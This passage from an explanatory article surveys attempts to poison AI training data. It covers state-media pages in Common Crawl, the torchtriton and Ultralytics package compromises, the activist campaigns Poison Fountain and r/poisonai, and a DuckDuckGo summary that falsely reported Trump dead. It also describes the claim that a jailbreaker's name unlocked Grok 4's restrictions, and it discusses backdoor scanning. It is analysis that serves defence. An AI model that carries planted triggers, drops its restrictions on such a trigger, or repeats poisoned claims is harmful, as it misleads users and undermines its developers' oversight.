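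Glassbridge, a network of sites that distribute Chinese state media, made a simpler mistake. Many of its pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archived copies are empty. A blind attacker could make the same mistake but could discover it, because anyone can search Common Crawl. They couldn't check whether their text passed a company's private filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that earlier research had not examined whether poisoned text survives this filtering, and introduces a method, HALFLIFE, to measure it.

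This propaganda resembles belief manipulation more than a backdoor, so the 250-document result, which DFRLab cites as a reason for concern, may not apply. Claims about the war in Ukraine compete with much other reporting, though the pages may have more influence in languages where little else is available.

### Compromised machine-learning software

Attackers have also got malicious code onto computers used to train models. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software. The daily test version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, depended on a component with the same name from PyTorch's own server. The standard installer gave priority to PyPI, so people who installed the test version on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package instead.

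According to PyTorch, the package collected system information, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them to an outside server. It ran only if the user's code loaded that component, and it did not affect the stable version of PyTorch. Wiz (2022) reports that the package's creator denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data. PyTorch renamed its component and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

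In December 2024, an attacker compromised the automated system that builds releases of Ultralytics, a computer-vision library. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) lists four affected versions, all since removed. The added code installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. The malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours, according to *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024). Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* reports almost 60 million downloads of the library, but that figure covers all its versions.

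The PyTorch attack stole data and the Ultralytics attack stole computing power, but neither is known to have planted a backdoor in a model. The attackers had much of the access that the loss-code attack requires, so the incidents are good evidence that someone could deliver such an attack. One possible reason it hasn't appeared is that login keys and cryptocurrency are valuable immediately, whereas a backdoor is valuable only if the victim trains a model, puts it into service and lets the attacker reach it.

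A backdoor would also be harder to clean up. PyTorch told its users to uninstall the malicious package and install a newer version. If the package had altered training instead, every model trained with it during those days would have kept its backdoor even after the user removed the package.

### Public campaigns to corrupt training data

In January 2026, a group of activists launched Poison Fountain, a project that openly tries to damage AI models. Futurism, citing The Register, reports that the project offers a practically endless supply of program code with logical errors and other bugs, which website owners can hide in their pages for AI companies' web crawlers to collect. A source in the project told The Register that its members work for major American AI companies.

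When Poison Fountain launched, nobody knew how many websites would take part or whether companies would filter the material out. No measured effect on a deployed model has become public since. The project's stated aim is general damage, so even complete success would not create a backdoor. It also hands out its poison publicly, so companies can collect samples and build filters for them.

A looser campaign grew on the discussion site Reddit. The group r/poisonai started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). In June, its members spread a story that Donald Trump had died of rabies after his vice president bit him. For a time, users of the search engine DuckDuckGo saw an AI summary stating that Trump was dead.

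According to the AI Incident Database, DuckDuckGo's answer cited a false news article, so the system had probably found the article through a web search and summarised it. AdNews writes that the language model had "absorbed" the story, which suggests instead that it learned the story in training. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a stunt surrounded by the same confusion. A journalist claimed on a web page to be the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, and leading chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours, far too soon for the page to have gone through training.

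An attacker who targets web search is not blind, because they can publish a page, ask the chatbot a question, and rewrite the page if they don't get the answer they wanted. As DFRLab points out, the operator can also undo the attack by blocking the page, without retraining the model. The hot-dog stunt shows how easily someone can mislead a search-based system, but it is not evidence that someone can plant a backdoor in a model's weights.

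TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that commercial chatbots are hard to poison because companies filter and review their data. It describes specialised models for hospitals, banks and government agencies as more attractive targets, since they often have narrower datasets and fewer security checks. The fine-tuning experiments partly support this, because a few dozen poisoned examples were often enough. An outsider would still need a way to get those examples into a hospital's private data.

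### The nearest claims to a real case

The closest thing to a report of a blind backdoor in a deployed model concerns Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. According to the security company Lakera, typing the online name of a well-known jailbreaker (someone who publishes ways around chatbots' safety rules) was enough to remove the model's restrictions. Lakera suggests that the name had become a trigger because Grok's training data contained so many of this person's posts.

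If that is right, public posts created a backdoor in a leading model, whether or not anyone intended it. But Lakera calls the explanation only "likely", and nobody outside xAI can check it against the training data. Earlier in 2025, the same jailbreaker got a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to produce obscene lyrics, and some observers called it training-data poisoning. According to The Stack, the jailbreaker said the trick instead relied on the model's search tool, which found instructions they had placed on the web months before. Without evidence from xAI, a search tool or some ordinary weakness in the model's safety training remains a possible explanation for the Grok case too.

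One published family of English and French language models, *Gaperon* (2025), certainly contains triggers planted during pretraining. Its developers added harmless poison to the training data so that particular sequences of text would make the models switch language, giving other researchers something to study. Because the developers controlled the whole pipeline and could measure the result, the models provide little evidence of what an outsider could do.

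### Why the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger is used. Microsoft (2026) built a scanner that looks for likely triggers in a model, partly by getting the model to repeat fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor. The scanner worked on models with up to 14 billion weights, mainly for backdoors that produce a fixed response. It requires the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on proprietary models available to them only through an online service.

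A short calculation shows how little the silence tells us. Let p be the probability, before considering any reports, that a certain model has a backdoor, and let d be the probability that someone would have found and reported the backdoor if it existed. If there are no reports, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 10%. If d is 80%, as it might be for an attack that affects every user, the lack of reports cuts the probability to about 2%. If d is 5%, the probability falls only to about 9.5%. These numbers are invented, but a low d seems realistic for a rare trigger in a proprietary model. For crude backdoors, d may be somewhat higher, because Microsoft found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often work too, which makes accidental discovery more likely.

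Failed attacks are as hard to detect as successful ones. A filter may have deleted hundreds of poisoned pages, or later training may have made them harmless, without the attacker or the developer knowing. The public record doesn't show how many people have tried blind attacks, so we can't use it to work out how often such attacks succeed.

Attackers may have had little interest so far. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues suggested that real attacks might be missing because researchers had mostly ignored the problem of getting poisoned data into a dataset. They showed how to do it in the same paper, so this explanation is now less convincing. Misleading a chatbot through web search is still quicker, and the results are easier to check, which may be enough for most people who want to manipulate one.

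To confirm a case, investigators would need to find a trigger, show that the model responds to it, and trace that response to material someone planted. DFRLab could link the RT article to Llama's weights because both Common Crawl and the model were public. Companies rarely publish their training data, so for most leading models only the developer could make such a link, and it might choose not to publish the result.
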